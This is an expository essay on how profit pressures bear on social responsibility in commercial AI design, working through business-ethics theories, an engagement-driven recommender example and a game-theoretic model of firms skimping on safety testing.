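# Profit and Social Responsibility in the Design of Commercial AI

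## What the question means and where it comes from

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs derive their behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer writes. Most people meet it in commercial products such as social media feeds, search engines, shop recommendations, chatbots and driving systems. The companies that sell these products must earn more than they spend or go out of business. Philosophers, economists and engineers disagree about how much room this leaves for social responsibility in the design of the products themselves.

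Social media platforms, for example, rank posts using software that predicts which ones will keep users reading, clicking and coming back. Companies measure this activity as "engagement" and often treat it as a proxy for revenue, because they make money from advertisements and can show more of them to users who stay longer. Posts that provoke anger may hold attention better than calm ones. If engineers rank inflammatory posts lower and users then spend 2 per cent less time on the platform, revenue also falls by 2 per cent, assuming the number of advertisements per minute and the price of each stay the same. The company would lose this revenue even though the public benefits from calmer debate.

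The engineers in this example face two demands. A systemic imperative is what a firm must do to succeed by the rules of the economy, above all to earn more than it spends. A moral imperative is what a firm ought to do whether or not it profits. Often a single design choice satisfies both. When it doesn't, many managers use market logic, the habit of judging a decision by its effect on revenue, growth and competitive position. By that standard, the calmer feed counts only as a 2 per cent loss.

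### Luhmann and Habermas

The distinction comes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), who described modern society as a set of separate systems, among them the economy, law, politics and science, which no central authority coordinates. Each system has a code, an either-or choice that determines what counts within it. The economy's code is payment or non-payment. A court's judgment matters economically as a sum that one party now owes, and a government's decision matters as money spent or withheld. On this view, the damage a feed does to public debate does not enter the platform's accounts until somebody pays or stops paying, for example because a regulator imposes a fine or an advertiser withdraws.

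Luhmann meant this as a description, not a recommendation, but it led him to doubt moral appeals to business. In a 1993 remark translated in *The risk and promise of business ethics* (2013), he joked that business ethics, like reason of state and English cooking, has to keep secret the fact that it does not exist. Valentinov, Hielscher and Pies, in *Emergence*, trace his view that moral talk works badly in modern society to the nature of the problems, many of which belong to a whole system and cannot be reduced to features of its parts. A coarse public debate would be a fair example, since it arises from many platforms, publishers and users, and a manager at any one company can truthfully say that the company did not cause it.

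Critics object that Luhmann assumed the systems were closed in this way without demonstrating it. They also object that his theory, which places people outside social systems, explains little about what a particular manager will decide. His scepticism also had limits. *The Ethics of Functional Differentiation* (2019) returns to his early work, in which fundamental human rights help keep the systems separate. The economy would then have a moral basis, even if it doesn't appear in the accounts.

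The philosopher Jürgen Habermas accepted much of Luhmann's account but rejected its conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he too regarded the market as a "norm-free" way of coordinating people, in which money takes the place of agreement. He saw large advantages in this, since prices move goods to where people need them without anyone having to discuss it. A firm's staff may work for all sorts of reasons, including moral ones, and the combined result is still profit for the owners.

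Habermas, however, would not accept that a system is justified just because it runs smoothly. He thought a norm is legitimate when the people it affects could agree to it after a fair exchange of reasons, and high sales cannot substitute for that. Luhmann, by contrast, had treated legitimacy as little more than citizens going along with binding decisions. Habermas used the word "colonisation" only for cases where money or administrative power displaces agreement in areas of life that depend on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a privatised hospital whose staff turn away patients who cannot pay, with no qualms, because they see only an economic transaction. A feed ranked for advertising revenue is plausibly another case, since Habermas thought public discussion had to be based on reasons.

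Two criticisms of Habermas bear on commercial AI. The sociologist Hans Joas replied that every sphere of action contains many types of action, so working in a market does not force anyone to act on market motives alone. This seems hard to deny of any office. If Joas is right, a firm can hold values other than profit, and the picture of a norm-free economy is exaggerated. The philosopher Herbert Schnädelbach pointed out that explaining how a society functions is different from justifying a moral judgment about it. Someone who shows that markets are eroding public debate must still argue why that is wrong and who has to stop it.

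The economist Peter Ulrich, at the University of St. Gallen, based his business ethics on Habermas's work. Ulrich (1994), in *Integrative Wirtschaftsethik als kritische Institutionenethik* ("integrative business ethics as a critical ethics of institutions"), disagreed with Karl Homann, who had asked how moral norms can take effect in a modern economy. Ulrich thought one must first ask under what ethical conditions the economy may legitimately operate, and only then how to make norms effective inside it. He did not object to markets as such, or to the common practice in institutional design of testing whether an arrangement would still serve the public if everyone in it were completely selfish. He objected that economists start with selfishness as the worst case to guard against and end by treating it as the ideal.

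### Hagendorff's objection and reply

In *Linking Human And Machine Behavior* (2021), Thilo Hagendorff, a technology ethicist at the University of Tübingen, applied the argument to machine learning. He proposed that developers train their systems on the behaviour of people selected by ethical criteria, and answered seven objections to the plan. The last, headed "Systemic Imperatives", is that beneficial machine learning contradicts the goals of the economy.

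He grants that profit and social responsibility often conflict, though not for every product. They coincide for self-driving cars, since a safer car should have a competitive advantage. But an online shop that steers customers towards sustainable, more expensive goods will lose some buyers, and a platform that promotes less engaging posts will lose some of the users whom advertisers pay to reach.

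He replies that the point of making an application beneficial is to override systemic imperatives where they harm particular people or society at large. He cites Luhmann for the idea that each social system has its own logic of success, and Habermas for the claim that succeeding by that logic "does not necessarily mean that this success is morally justified". He aims his proposal at established products whose makers intend to profit from them, unlike the usual projects in AI for the public good, such as crisis response or wildlife preservation, many of which already follow moral imperatives. He concedes that the idea is difficult to put into practice where monetary considerations dominate completely, but he argues that companies should never treat profit as their only target and can adopt the approach once they count social responsibility among their values.

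Hagendorff (2020) had already made the argument in almost the same words in a preprint, *Ethical behavior in humans and machines*. Elsewhere in the preprint, he wrote that the search for good data should not serve marketability. In 2021 he changed this to say that it should not "primarily" do so, which leaves room for responsible design that also sells.

The reply succeeds against someone who thinks profit settles the moral question, because a cost to the company should be weighed but doesn't refute the proposal. But the objection can also be a practical one, that firms will not carry out the proposal or will not survive if they do. Here Hagendorff's condition comes close to assuming what he needs to show. Firms can act responsibly once they value responsibility, but he doesn't explain why they would come to value it. A founder's convictions, pressure from staff, or the prospect of regulation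 might lead them to, and Hagendorff does not choose among these. Nor does he describe what would keep a firm committed when a competitor keeps the inflammatory posts and takes the advertisers, or when new owners arrive who never shared the commitment. He does expect that a feed trained on his principles would leave "everyone … better off". That can be true only if the platform's shareholders somehow recover their lost revenue, or if "everyone" does not include them.

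In the one corporate decision Hagendorff describes, Facebook's leadership rejected advice from internal committees to lower the recommendation scores of content from "superusers" on the far left and far right, very active people who spread a disproportionate share of misinformation. Hagendorff calls his source, a 2020 newsletter item, rare, and he gives no reason for the refusal. The leadership may have feared losing engagement or being accused of political bias, or may have doubted that a company should score people's posts by their politics.

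### Whether firms ought to, can, and do

Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether a firm ought to give up revenue for the sake of people outside it. This is a moral question, and sales data can't settle it. Milton Friedman's argument that managers owe their loyalty to the owners addresses this question, as does the work of Habermas and Ulrich. The second is whether a firm can give up revenue and stay in business, which depends on its competitors, its investors, the law and how much it gives up. The third is whether firms actually do give up revenue, which can be checked against what they have done.

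The objection Hagendorff considers is mostly about what firms can do, but his reply is mostly about what they ought to do, so it doesn't directly address the objection. The Facebook episode shows what one firm did, but it is poor evidence that the company could not have done otherwise, since its own committees thought it could.

The questions overlap in one respect. Most moral philosophers hold that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so a firm that really cannot afford the calmer feed has an excuse. This gives every firm a motive to claim that it cannot afford the change. Ulrich's phrase for the resulting suspicion was *Sachzwang oder Denkzwang* (is the constraint in the facts, or only in the thinking?). Even a sound excuse may only shift the duty to others. If one platform cannot act alone but all of them could act under a common rule, the duty falls to legislators and the industry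 as a whole.

### Responsibility that pays and responsibility that costs

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is what a firm does for people other than its owners beyond what the law requires. *Rethinking corporate responsibility in the age of Artificial Intelligence* (Pazdera, 2026) adds a requirement from the business ethics tradition that a firm be able to explain its decisions and justify them to the people they affect. This is harder when a statistical model made the decision and nobody can say exactly why.

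*Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Digital Responsibility* (Jones and Wynn, 2023) reviews definitions of corporate digital responsibility, a term sometimes used in writing about technology firms. The researchers it cites disagree about how responsibility relates to profit. One group expects responsible conduct to win trust and competitive advantage, while another traces the whole problem to trade-offs between good practice and opportunities for profit. Both can be right about different cases. Profit-compatible responsibility pays for itself through customers, staff or avoided liability, while costly responsibility lowers profit even after all such gains are counted.

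Suppose, with invented figures, that the platform earns $1,000 million a year from advertising and the calmer feed costs it $20 million of that. It gets back $9 million from advertisers who dislike appearing next to abuse, $3 million because fewer engineers resign, and $4 million from avoided lawsuits. The change is still costly, with a net loss of $4 million. If a new law then adds an expected $10 million in fines for platforms that leave their feeds unchanged, the same change produces a net gain of $6 million. Whether a responsible change is costly therefore depends as much on the company's circumstances as on the change itself, and governments can alter those circumstances. In practice, a company has to estimate most of these figures in advance and can easily get them wrong.

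The cases that matter most morally are those where acting responsibly costs a company money. *The risk and promise of business ethics* argues that where customers are already buying the better product, there is no ethical tension and the market will sort things out by itself. A firm that sells safer cars at a profit has done something good, but this is little evidence of what it would do if safety lost money.

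Ethics washing is the use of ethical language or ethical bodies to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct, so no one can detect it by reading a firm's principles alone. Jones and Wynn quote a definition of responsibility that requires only that a firm use technology in ways "perceived as" responsible, which a firm could satisfy without changing what it does. They found that four large technology companies all acknowledged responsibilities for AI but paid little attention to several significant issues. That might be ethics washing or incomplete reporting. Companies that report voluntarily tend to publish what flatters them, so it is hard to tell why they leave something out. Pazdera describes a similar practice, in which firms meet new rules through documentation and formal procedure but leave the underlying ethical questions unresolved, though the people doing the paperwork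 may be sincere.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects alongside shareholders' returns. Its directors may legally accept a lower profit for the sake of that purpose.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single method covers all of this. Philosophical and economic argument can establish what follows from a premise, such as whether a duty to shareholders rules out other duties, or how large a cost a careful firm could bear when competing with a careless rival. But it cannot establish that the premise holds at any actual company. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause because the researchers decide who faces which incentive, but a student playing for a few dollars may not behave like a board with a quarterly target.

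Training experiments show whether ethically chosen data changes a model's behavior and how it affects accuracy. A good result shows that such a model is technically possible, but not whether anyone would sell it. The best measurements of what companies lose by acting responsibly come from tests on live products, which record what real users do when the feed or chatbot changes. But most of these tests are short, and the company often decides who may run them.

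Audits compare a firm's promises with its conduct, which makes them the natural check on ethics washing, but they rarely reveal motives. Interviews reveal more about motives, though people tend to describe their own part kindly, and those who agree to talk may not be typical. Cases in which a firm had to choose between its stated principles and revenue come closest to showing whether it acts responsibly under pressure when doing so costs money. Such cases are few, the famous ones are probably not typical, and outsiders seldom find out what the rejected option would have earned.

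## Arguments about whether a firm may and can give up profit

Suppose a video platform has trained its recommender, the software that chooses what each user sees next, to predict what will keep people watching. It works so well that many users stay up later than they want to. The engineers propose retraining it on a different target, such as whether users say the next morning that they are glad they watched. People would watch less, so the platform would show fewer advertisements and make less profit. The managers have to decide whether they may give up that profit on the owners' behalf, and whether the company can afford to.

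### A test for a single firm

Four quantities describe the money at stake. Let *c* be the profit the platform loses when people watch less, *r* the revenue it gains from people who value the change (parents who take out a subscription, say), *l* the liability it avoids in lawsuits and fines, and *w* the profit its owners are willing to forgo. Profit alone is reason enough to retrain the recommender if

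*r* + *l* ≥ *c*.

Otherwise a gap remains, and the owners must be willing to cover it:

*c* − *r* − *l* ≤ *w*.

In a hypothetical example, a platform has revenue of 100 a year, with *c* = 4, *r* = 1 and *l* = 1.5. The gains, *r* + *l*, come to 2.5, which leaves a gap of 1.5 below *c*. Owners willing to forgo 2 can approve the change, but owners willing to forgo only 1 will not. The gap is 1.5 per cent of revenue, but it comes out of profit. A platform that keeps 20 of its 100 as profit would lose 7.5 per cent of that profit, while one that keeps only 3 would lose half.

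The test leaves out rivals, whose conduct would change *c*. It also leaves out that somebody has to choose to bear the 1.5. Usually the owners do, though executives could take smaller bonuses or staff could accept lower pay. Most of the philosophical disagreement is about who may make this choice and whether anyone is entitled to refuse.

### Friedman and other people's money

The economist Milton Friedman argues in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) that the 1.5 does not belong to the manager who proposes to spend it. In his view, the owners employ an executive to run the business as they wish, which will generally mean making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". A social responsibility beyond this means something only if it sometimes requires the executive to act against the owners' interests. The cost then falls on shareholders through lower returns, on customers through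 higher prices or on workers through lower wages, and any of them could have given the money to the cause themselves. The executive is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, without the elections and courts that restrain a government.

Friedman also doubted that executives would pursue social goals well. He argued that an executive chosen for skill at making and selling a product has no special knowledge of how to fight inflation, Friedman's main example, and no way to tell how large a sacrifice is appropriate. The shareholders may also dismiss an executive who tries.

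Friedman would not object to retraining the recommender if *r* + *l* covered *c*, though he would dislike the platform calling it social responsibility. He thought companies often used the phrase to disguise self-interest. With a gap of 1.5, he would say the managers should refuse unless the owners want the change. Summaries of Friedman usually understate the importance of that condition. He saw no objection to a sole proprietor giving up profit, and he accepted that owners may set up a corporation for some other purpose, such as running a hospital. He therefore allowed that *w* could be positive, but he expected it to be near zero in most companies and denied that managers could supply it themselves.

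His point about expertise is weak in this case. An executive may know little about inflation, but the platform's engineers know at least as well as anyone outside the company what the recommender does to users, and legislators who wanted to regulate it would have to start by asking them.

The comparison with taxation has a deeper problem, because it assumes that the owners were entitled to the 1.5. Giving money to a good cause differs from ceasing to earn it by harming people. If it is wrong to profit from keeping people awake against their own wishes, a manager who stops doing so takes nothing the owners had a right to. Friedman accepted this reasoning for fraud and for whatever ethical custom forbids, but he did not say what such custom forbids. A critic could argue that it forbids designing products to be hard to stop using, but would have to show that this custom exists in societies that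 tolerate casinos and cigarettes.

### Owners with moral preferences

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, keep Friedman's premise that managers serve the owners but drop the assumption that owners want only money. Some shareholders pay extra for fair-trade coffee or an electric car. If one of them would spend $100 to prevent $120 worth of pollution, Hart and Zingales see no reason why she would want a company she partly owns to act differently.

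Friedman's natural reply is that the company should earn the money and let shareholders give it away. Hart and Zingales agree where the profit and the harm are separable, as with corporate gifts to charity, since shareholders can donate as easily as the firm can. But shareholders often cannot undo harm as easily as the firm can avoid it. Their example is Walmart's sale of the high-capacity magazines that gunmen have used in mass killings. Shareholders who spent the profits on gun control might achieve less than Walmart would by not selling the magazines.

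The recommender looks more like the magazines than like a charitable gift. The platform earns its money from the same hours that users regret, and a shareholder who donates her dividend to a sleep charity can't undo that loss. She could perhaps fund software that helps people block the feed, so the harm can be partly separated from the profit. But the platform can probably fix the problem much more cheaply by changing what it trains the recommender to do.

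In their model, a company chooses between a clean action, which earns a profit of π_clean and harms nobody, and a dirty one, which earns π_dirty and does damage *d* to people outside the company. Each shareholder puts a weight λ on that damage, from 0 for someone indifferent to it to 1 for someone who minds it as much as an equal loss of profit. A shareholder votes for the clean action if

λ > (π_dirty − π_clean) / *d*.

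The size of a shareholder's holding doesn't affect her vote, because the model assumes that she feels responsible for the damage in proportion to the shares she owns. In the paper's example, the clean action earns $100, while the dirty one earns $150 and causes $60 of pollution damage. She votes for the clean action only if λ, the weight she gives the damage relative to profit, exceeds 50/60, or five-sixths.

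For the recommender, the difference in profit is 1.5. If the harm to users is worth 6, again an invented figure, any shareholder with a λ above 0.25 will vote to retrain. If the harm is worth 2, the threshold rises to 0.75. If it is worth less than 1.5, nobody will vote to retrain, because the lost profit would exceed the harm prevented. The formula therefore gives *w* a definite meaning, since the most that a shareholder would agree to forgo is λ times *d*. When shareholders vote, the median λ determines the outcome.

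Hart and Zingales expect that, without a shareholder vote, companies will move towards the dirty action even if most shareholders oppose it. Suppose a clean company is worth 100 and would be worth 150 if it turned dirty. A bidder who cares only about money offers 120 for any shares holders will sell, and announces that after winning control he will force out the remaining holders at 110. A shareholder who would have voted to stay clean sells. Her few shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she feels little responsibility for it, and if the bid succeeds she gets 120 instead of 110. If she expects it to fail, she can sell at 120 and buy back at 100. The bidder gains 30. Nobody makes the opposite bid, because a buyer who paid 150 for a dirty company and cleaned it up would lose 50.

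The paper calls this "amoral drift". It argues that the drift has weakened in the United States, where court decisions and takeover defences now give shareholders something close to a vote on hostile bids. The drift persists, the paper argues, to the extent that boards and fund managers mistakenly believe they have a duty to maximise market value.

They propose that boards poll shareholders on the main moral choices a company faces. They concede that managers might pass off their own interests as ethics, and that shareholders' moral views could differ so much that voting gives no sensible answer, in which case market value might be the best available goal. The outcome also depends on who holds the votes. When Friedman wrote, households owned 80 per cent of publicly traded American shares. By 2017 they owned 27 per cent and institutions 60 per cent, so fund managers cast most of the votes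 on behalf of savers they seldom consult. At companies where a founder keeps voting control, such as Google and Facebook, the founder's λ counts for more than the median shareholder's.

Some evidence suggests that *w* is above zero for at least some investors. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, including demands that may reduce market value. But these shareholders may be far from the median. Even a perfect vote would protect users only as far as shareholders cared about them, and would give them no protection if every owner of the platform had a λ of zero.

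### Heath's market failures approach

The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that firms have duties to users that don't depend on the owners' sympathy. In his view, society should let firms pursue profit because, under certain conditions, such as good information, real competition and no harm to outsiders, profit-seeking leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome, one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. If that is what makes profit-seeking acceptable, firms shouldn't profit from the absence of those conditions. This duty holds even where no law requires it, because regulators can't detect and forbid every market failure.

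The resulting rules include keeping costs off third parties and reducing the gap between what a firm knows about its product and what its customers know. According to a review of *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, Heath's 2014 collection of essays, many business ethicists would accept such rules. Heath differs in deriving these rules from efficiency, without relying on contested ideas of rights or fairness.

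On this approach, *w* no longer matters. If the 1.5 comes from exploiting a market failure, the platform must give it up whatever its owners prefer. Some of it plausibly does, because the platform has tested what keeps people watching, while users don't know what target the engineers chose. The employers and children of exhausted users are also harmed, at no expense to the platform.

It is harder to say whether the compulsion is inefficient. Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, and by that standard a user who watched until two in the morning wanted to, so the recommender would be serving the user's preferences efficiently. It is inefficient only if the user's regret the next morning is better evidence of what they want than their choice the night before, and the concept of efficiency alone may not be enough to determine which is better evidence. A platform might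 even satisfy the rule about information by telling users plainly what it trains the recommender to do, without changing the training.

Endörfer and Larue (2024) argue in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that Heath's approach permits significant harms even under perfect competition. They add that in real markets it asks too much of managers if the aim is still to reach efficiency, and too little if it is not. Part of the difficulty is the economic theory of the second best, which holds that when several conditions for efficiency fail together, fixing one of them may not bring the market closer to efficiency. A manager who gives up the 1.5 therefore can't be sure of having improved anything by Heath's measure.

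*Between Market Failures and Justice Failures* (Blunden, 2022) discusses Abraham Singer's objection that Heath gives managers no duties concerning equality. Singer thinks managers should also help reduce political, social and economic inequalities. Pareto efficiency takes no account of who bears a loss, so if the recommender did most of its damage to teenagers from poor families, Heath's approach would give the platform no additional reason to change it.

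### Stakeholder theory and its critics

Stakeholders are the groups that a company affects or that can affect it, such as customers, workers, suppliers and neighbours. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Shareholders vs. Stakeholders Debate* describes stakeholder theory as the view that managers must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other groups, even if this lowers returns. R. Edward Freeman, who developed the theory, puts less weight on conflict. In *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”*, Freeman, Wicks and Parmar (2004) describe business as a deal from which customers, workers, suppliers, communities and shareholders all keep gaining. They say profit results from a good deal and should not drive it. They also argue that managers who believe their only duty is to make money will find it easier to excuse harming everyone else, citing Enron and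 WorldCom.

A manager who followed Freeman would ask what kind of relationship the platform wants with its users. A relationship that users regret every morning is hard to defend, so the manager has a reason to retrain the recommender. But Freeman and colleagues expect managers to settle conflicts so that no group leaves. This works for suppliers and skilled engineers, who will leave if the company treats them badly enough, but works poorly for compulsive users, who keep coming back. The more addictive the recommender is, the less the platform can rely on departures to detect a problem.

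In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Harvard legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) reject the theory, though they share its concern for the people companies harm. They divide it into two versions. In the instrumental version, managers treat stakeholders well when this benefits shareholders, so they should retrain if *r* + *l* ≥ *c*. Friedman would agree. In the pluralistic version, the welfare of users matters for its own sake, and managers may spend the 1.5 on it. But supporters generally let managers decide which groups count and how to weigh them, so the outcome depends on what managers want, and their pay and jobs give them strong reasons to favour shareholders.

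Some American states have "constituency statutes", which allow directors to consider stakeholders' interests. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) report that when corporate leaders in those states negotiated the sale of their companies, they bargained for shareholders and for themselves but made little effort to protect anyone else.

The article also examines a 2019 pledge by the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, to deliver value to all stakeholders. Twenty public companies had chief executives who both signed the pledge and sat on the association's board. Ten of these companies amended their governance guidelines in the following year, but nine of the ten did not change their statement of corporate purpose. The tenth, S&P Global, added that addressing other stakeholders' concerns advances the interests of shareholders.

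This is good evidence that permission and promises change little by themselves. It may not apply to product decisions, because executives who sell a company may be about to leave it, whereas those who run a platform must keep dealing with its users and engineers.

The other half of the objection concerns accountability. Stakeholder theorists of this kind don't propose to let users elect directors or sue them. A manager whose profits fall can tell shareholders that she was protecting users, and the users have no way to check on her or remove her. She might use that freedom to retrain the recommender, or just to excuse poor results. Bebchuk and Tallarita also fear that the promise of voluntary protection will weaken demands for laws, which they consider much more effective. In the test, a law raises *l*, which can close the gap without relying on anyone's goodwill.

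Their argument counts against relying on managers' discretion, but it doesn't show that users' interests don't matter. It is also weaker against Hart and Zingales, whose managers would carry out a shareholder vote. Friedman's managers also have more discretion than he implies, because they have to guess what will be profitable in ten years. An executive who wants to retrain the recommender can nearly always find an optimistic forecast for *r* to justify it.

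### What company law permits

American law makes such forecasts useful. About 70 per cent of the American companies that joined the Business Roundtable's pledge are Delaware corporations, according to Bebchuk and Tallarita, and Delaware's courts put shareholders first. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled on a dispute at Craigslist, a classified advertising website. Its controlling owners had adopted a takeover defence to protect its community culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The judge would not accept a policy that openly aimed not to maximise the company's economic value for its stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, likewise concluded that directors may promote other groups' interests only as a means to stockholders' welfare.

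In practice boards have wide latitude to give up profit. Hart and Zingales explain that courts rarely overrule a business decision unless the directors enriched themselves or said outright that they were not maximising value. Their example is Martin Shkreli, the chief executive who raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold and claimed that his duty to shareholders required it. They argue that he could safely have declined to raise the price by pointing to the damage to the company's reputation.

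The platform's board can therefore retrain the recommender if it believes, and records, that users' trust will pay off over time. It would be taking a legal risk if it recorded that it expected to lose 1.5 a year indefinitely and thought the benefit to users justified the loss. This gives a board that does accept a permanent loss good reason to describe it as an investment, so outsiders who read its statements may mistake responsibility that lowers profit for responsibility that raises it.

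### Three sources of responsible conduct

In *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2010) distinguish three possible meanings of CSR: a longer view of profit, good works that a firm does on behalf of its stakeholders, and philanthropy that insiders initiate. Each is a different way of dealing with the gap.

Managers who take a longer view may find there is no gap. Lawsuits and the benefits of a better reputation both take years to arrive, so a manager whose bonus depends on this year's results will tend to underestimate both *r* and *l*. Suppose *r* is 1 in the first year but rises to 3 by the third, because fewer users delete the application in disgust. The yearly gains are then 4.5 against a cost of 4. Whether the change pays overall depends on how long the gains last and how heavily the company discounts the future.

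In the delegated case, people want some good done and have the firm do it for them. Customers contribute by paying more, which raises *r*. Employees may accept lower wages to work on a product they are proud of, which has the same effect on profit. Owners contribute through *w*. None of this violates Friedman's principle if the people paying have agreed, and it may be the cheapest way to do the good they want when only the firm can change the product.

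Friedman is really objecting to insider-initiated philanthropy. If the owners would give up 1 in profit and the managers spend 1.5 because they personally dislike what the recommender does, the extra 0.5 is the owners' money, spent without their consent. The managers could avoid the objection by taking the 0.5 out of their own pay. They could also argue, as Heath does, that owners have no right to money made by exploiting users' ignorance.

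Outsiders can't easily tell the three apart, because in each case the platform retrains its recommender and announces that it cares about its users. Real decisions probably combine them, since Bénabou and Tirole trace responsible behaviour to a mixture of motives. The distinction still helps predict which changes will last. A change that depends on one executive's convictions may end when that executive leaves, while one that pays for itself is more likely to survive a new owner.

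### Conditions outside the firm

In *Why Would Corporations Behave in Socially Responsible Ways?* (2007), the sociologist John Campbell turned from firms' motives to their circumstances. He set a modest standard under which a firm must not knowingly harm its stakeholders and must correct any harm it discovers it has done. The platform falls short when it carries on after its own research shows that users are losing sleep. Campbell then proposed conditions under which firms are more likely to meet the standard.

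Campbell expected firms to behave better when they are financially healthy. A gap of 1.5 would inconvenience the platform that earns 20 but threaten the one that earns 3, even if the same people ran both. Campbell also expected better behavior where the state enforces strong regulations, especially if these were negotiated between government, companies and other groups, and where an industry polices itself effectively. Regulation and self-policing mainly raise *l*. Journalists, campaigners and institutional investors who monitor companies can also raise *l*, and they can raise *r* by telling customers which products deserve their money. Business schools and trade associations that treat responsibility as normal may raise *w*, as may regular discussions with employees and community groups.

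These were hypotheses for other researchers to test, but they help explain why a firm would come to value responsibility and what would keep it committed, which Hagendorff left open. Campbell proposes that much of the commitment comes from the firm's surroundings. Two platforms with equally decent managers could make opposite decisions about the same recommender because only one operates under an effective regulator.

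Strine (2025), in *Confronting AI's Ethical Mirror Test*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI companies. He argues that without strong legal limits, business leaders who want to act well will give way when stockholders demand that they keep up with less scrupulous competitors. He points to tobacco, leaded petrol and opioids as industries that did great harm before the law restrained them. Strine also wants to change directors' duty so that they must consider workers, consumers, communities and the environment as well as stockholders, and to make leaders more accountable for doing so. This partly answers Bebchuk and Tallarita's objection, though much would depend on who could enforce the duty.

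None of these arguments can establish how large *c*, *r*, *l* and *w* are at a real company. A platform might lose 4 per cent of its revenue by retraining its recommender, or almost nothing if people who sleep better stay customers longer. Nobody can deduce how many parents would pay for a subscription, what a jury would award, or what shareholders would give up if asked. How much the moral dispute matters in practice depends on these figures. If *c* were 2.5 instead of 4, the gap in the example would disappear, and even Friedman would tell the managers to make the change.

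## Models of competition between responsible and careless firms

A company whose owners would accept a lower profit may still be unable to act responsibly if its rivals do not. The one-firm test assumes that *c*, the profit lost, is fixed, but in a competitive market it depends on what other firms do. Suppose the video platform retrains its recommender while a rival keeps the old kind. Some users find the rival's feed harder to put down and spend their evenings there, and advertisers follow them. Investors see the platform growing more slowly and buy shares in the rival instead, which makes it more expensive for the platform to raise money. As the platform's share price falls, engineers who hold its shares look for other jobs. If all this raises *c* from 4 to 9 while the gains stay at 2.5, the gap grows from 1.5 to 6.5, which is more than the 2 that the owners are willing to forgo.

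### Why safe products usually pay

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) examine how this could happen to companies that develop AI. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They define responsible development as testing a system for safety and security, studying its likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it if it falls short. This takes time and money, and a company may never recover the expense through higher sales or fewer lawsuits.

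Askell and colleagues argue that companies in most industries have good commercial reasons to make safe products. Customers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it or buy another, and its maker's reputation suffers. Courts can order the maker to compensate people the product injures, and regulators can fine it. If everyone knew how much harm each product was likely to do and markets worked well, companies would spend the right amount on safety without any appeal to conscience. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't race each other to sell untested medicines. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that these pressures already make them pay for much of the harm that a bad drug does.

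### Why the same incentives may fail for AI

These incentives work only if somebody can tell how dangerous a product is and can penalize its producer. Passengers cannot inspect the software that flies an aircraft, and buyers of a complex machine learning model are equally unable to judge its safety, since even its developers struggle to explain its decisions. Waiting to see which systems cause accidents is a poor method if the accidents are catastrophic. Developers may also be overconfident and release a harmful system in good faith. Regulators who know no more than the developers may be too strict or too lax.

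Liability law works poorly for AI because the people harmed are often not the customers. When courts buy software to assess defendants before trial, for example, its biases harm the defendants rather than the courts. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are so diffuse that nobody could prove which company caused them. A major disaster could also cost more than a company or its insurer can pay, and a company has no financial reason to limit the size of a disaster if it would go bankrupt either way.

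Regulation could fill some of these gaps, but legislators need to understand the technology to write good rules, and AI companies can move to another country fairly easily. Few laws dealt specifically with AI when Askell and colleagues wrote. The European Union has since adopted its AI Act, but relocation is as much a problem as before. Askell and colleagues also consider a sudden technical leap that puts one developer years ahead of the rest. Such a company might have little need to satisfy customers, and courts might act too late to restrain it.

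The paper gives reasons to expect weak incentives but does not measure how weak they are. It also assumes that the first company to build a kind of system gains at least a moderate advantage, for example by securing scarce talent and data or by making it inconvenient for users to switch. Askell and colleagues admit that this may be false. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better than the leader. If so, a developer loses little by moving more slowly.

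### A game with two firms

If being first does matter, a company that cuts its safety spending improves its own chances and worsens its rivals' chances, which gives them a reason to cut safety spending too. To model this as a game, suppose two companies are developing competing software for medical advice, and each must decide whether to test it thoroughly or cut corners. The table gives illustrative earnings for one company under each combination of choices, and the other company would earn the same in its position.

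| The company's choice | Rival takes care | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Takes care | 10 | 5 |
| Cuts corners | 13 | 7 |
| Cuts corners and pays a charge of 4 | 9 | 3 |

Without the charge, a company whose rival takes care earns 10 by also taking care and 13 by cutting corners. If the rival cuts corners, the company earns 5 by taking care and 7 by cutting corners. Cutting corners is therefore more profitable whatever the rival does, so both companies do it and earn 7 each. If both had taken care, each would have earned 10 and patients would have been better off.

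Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each expects to do better by defecting. Such problems can benefit the public. For example, companies in a price war would all prefer higher prices, and competition law exists partly to stop them from agreeing to charge them. In the medical software case, however, the companies' failure to cooperate hurts their customers too.

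Now suppose that a regulator charges 4 to any company that cuts corners. If its rival takes care, a company earns 10 by taking care and 9 by cutting corners. If its rival cuts corners, it earns 5 by taking care and 3 by cutting corners. Taking care is now the better choice in either case, so both companies do it and earn 10. Neither pays the charge, and each earns 3 more than it did without the charge. This is one reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation of its own industry.

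The charge has to exceed 3, the extra profit from cutting corners when the rival is careful. With a charge of 2.5, a company would still do better to cut corners against a careful rival (10.5 against 10), though not against a careless one (4.5 against 5), so the likely result is one careful company and one careless one. A regulator that detects only one case in ten needs a fine of 40 to produce an expected charge of 4.

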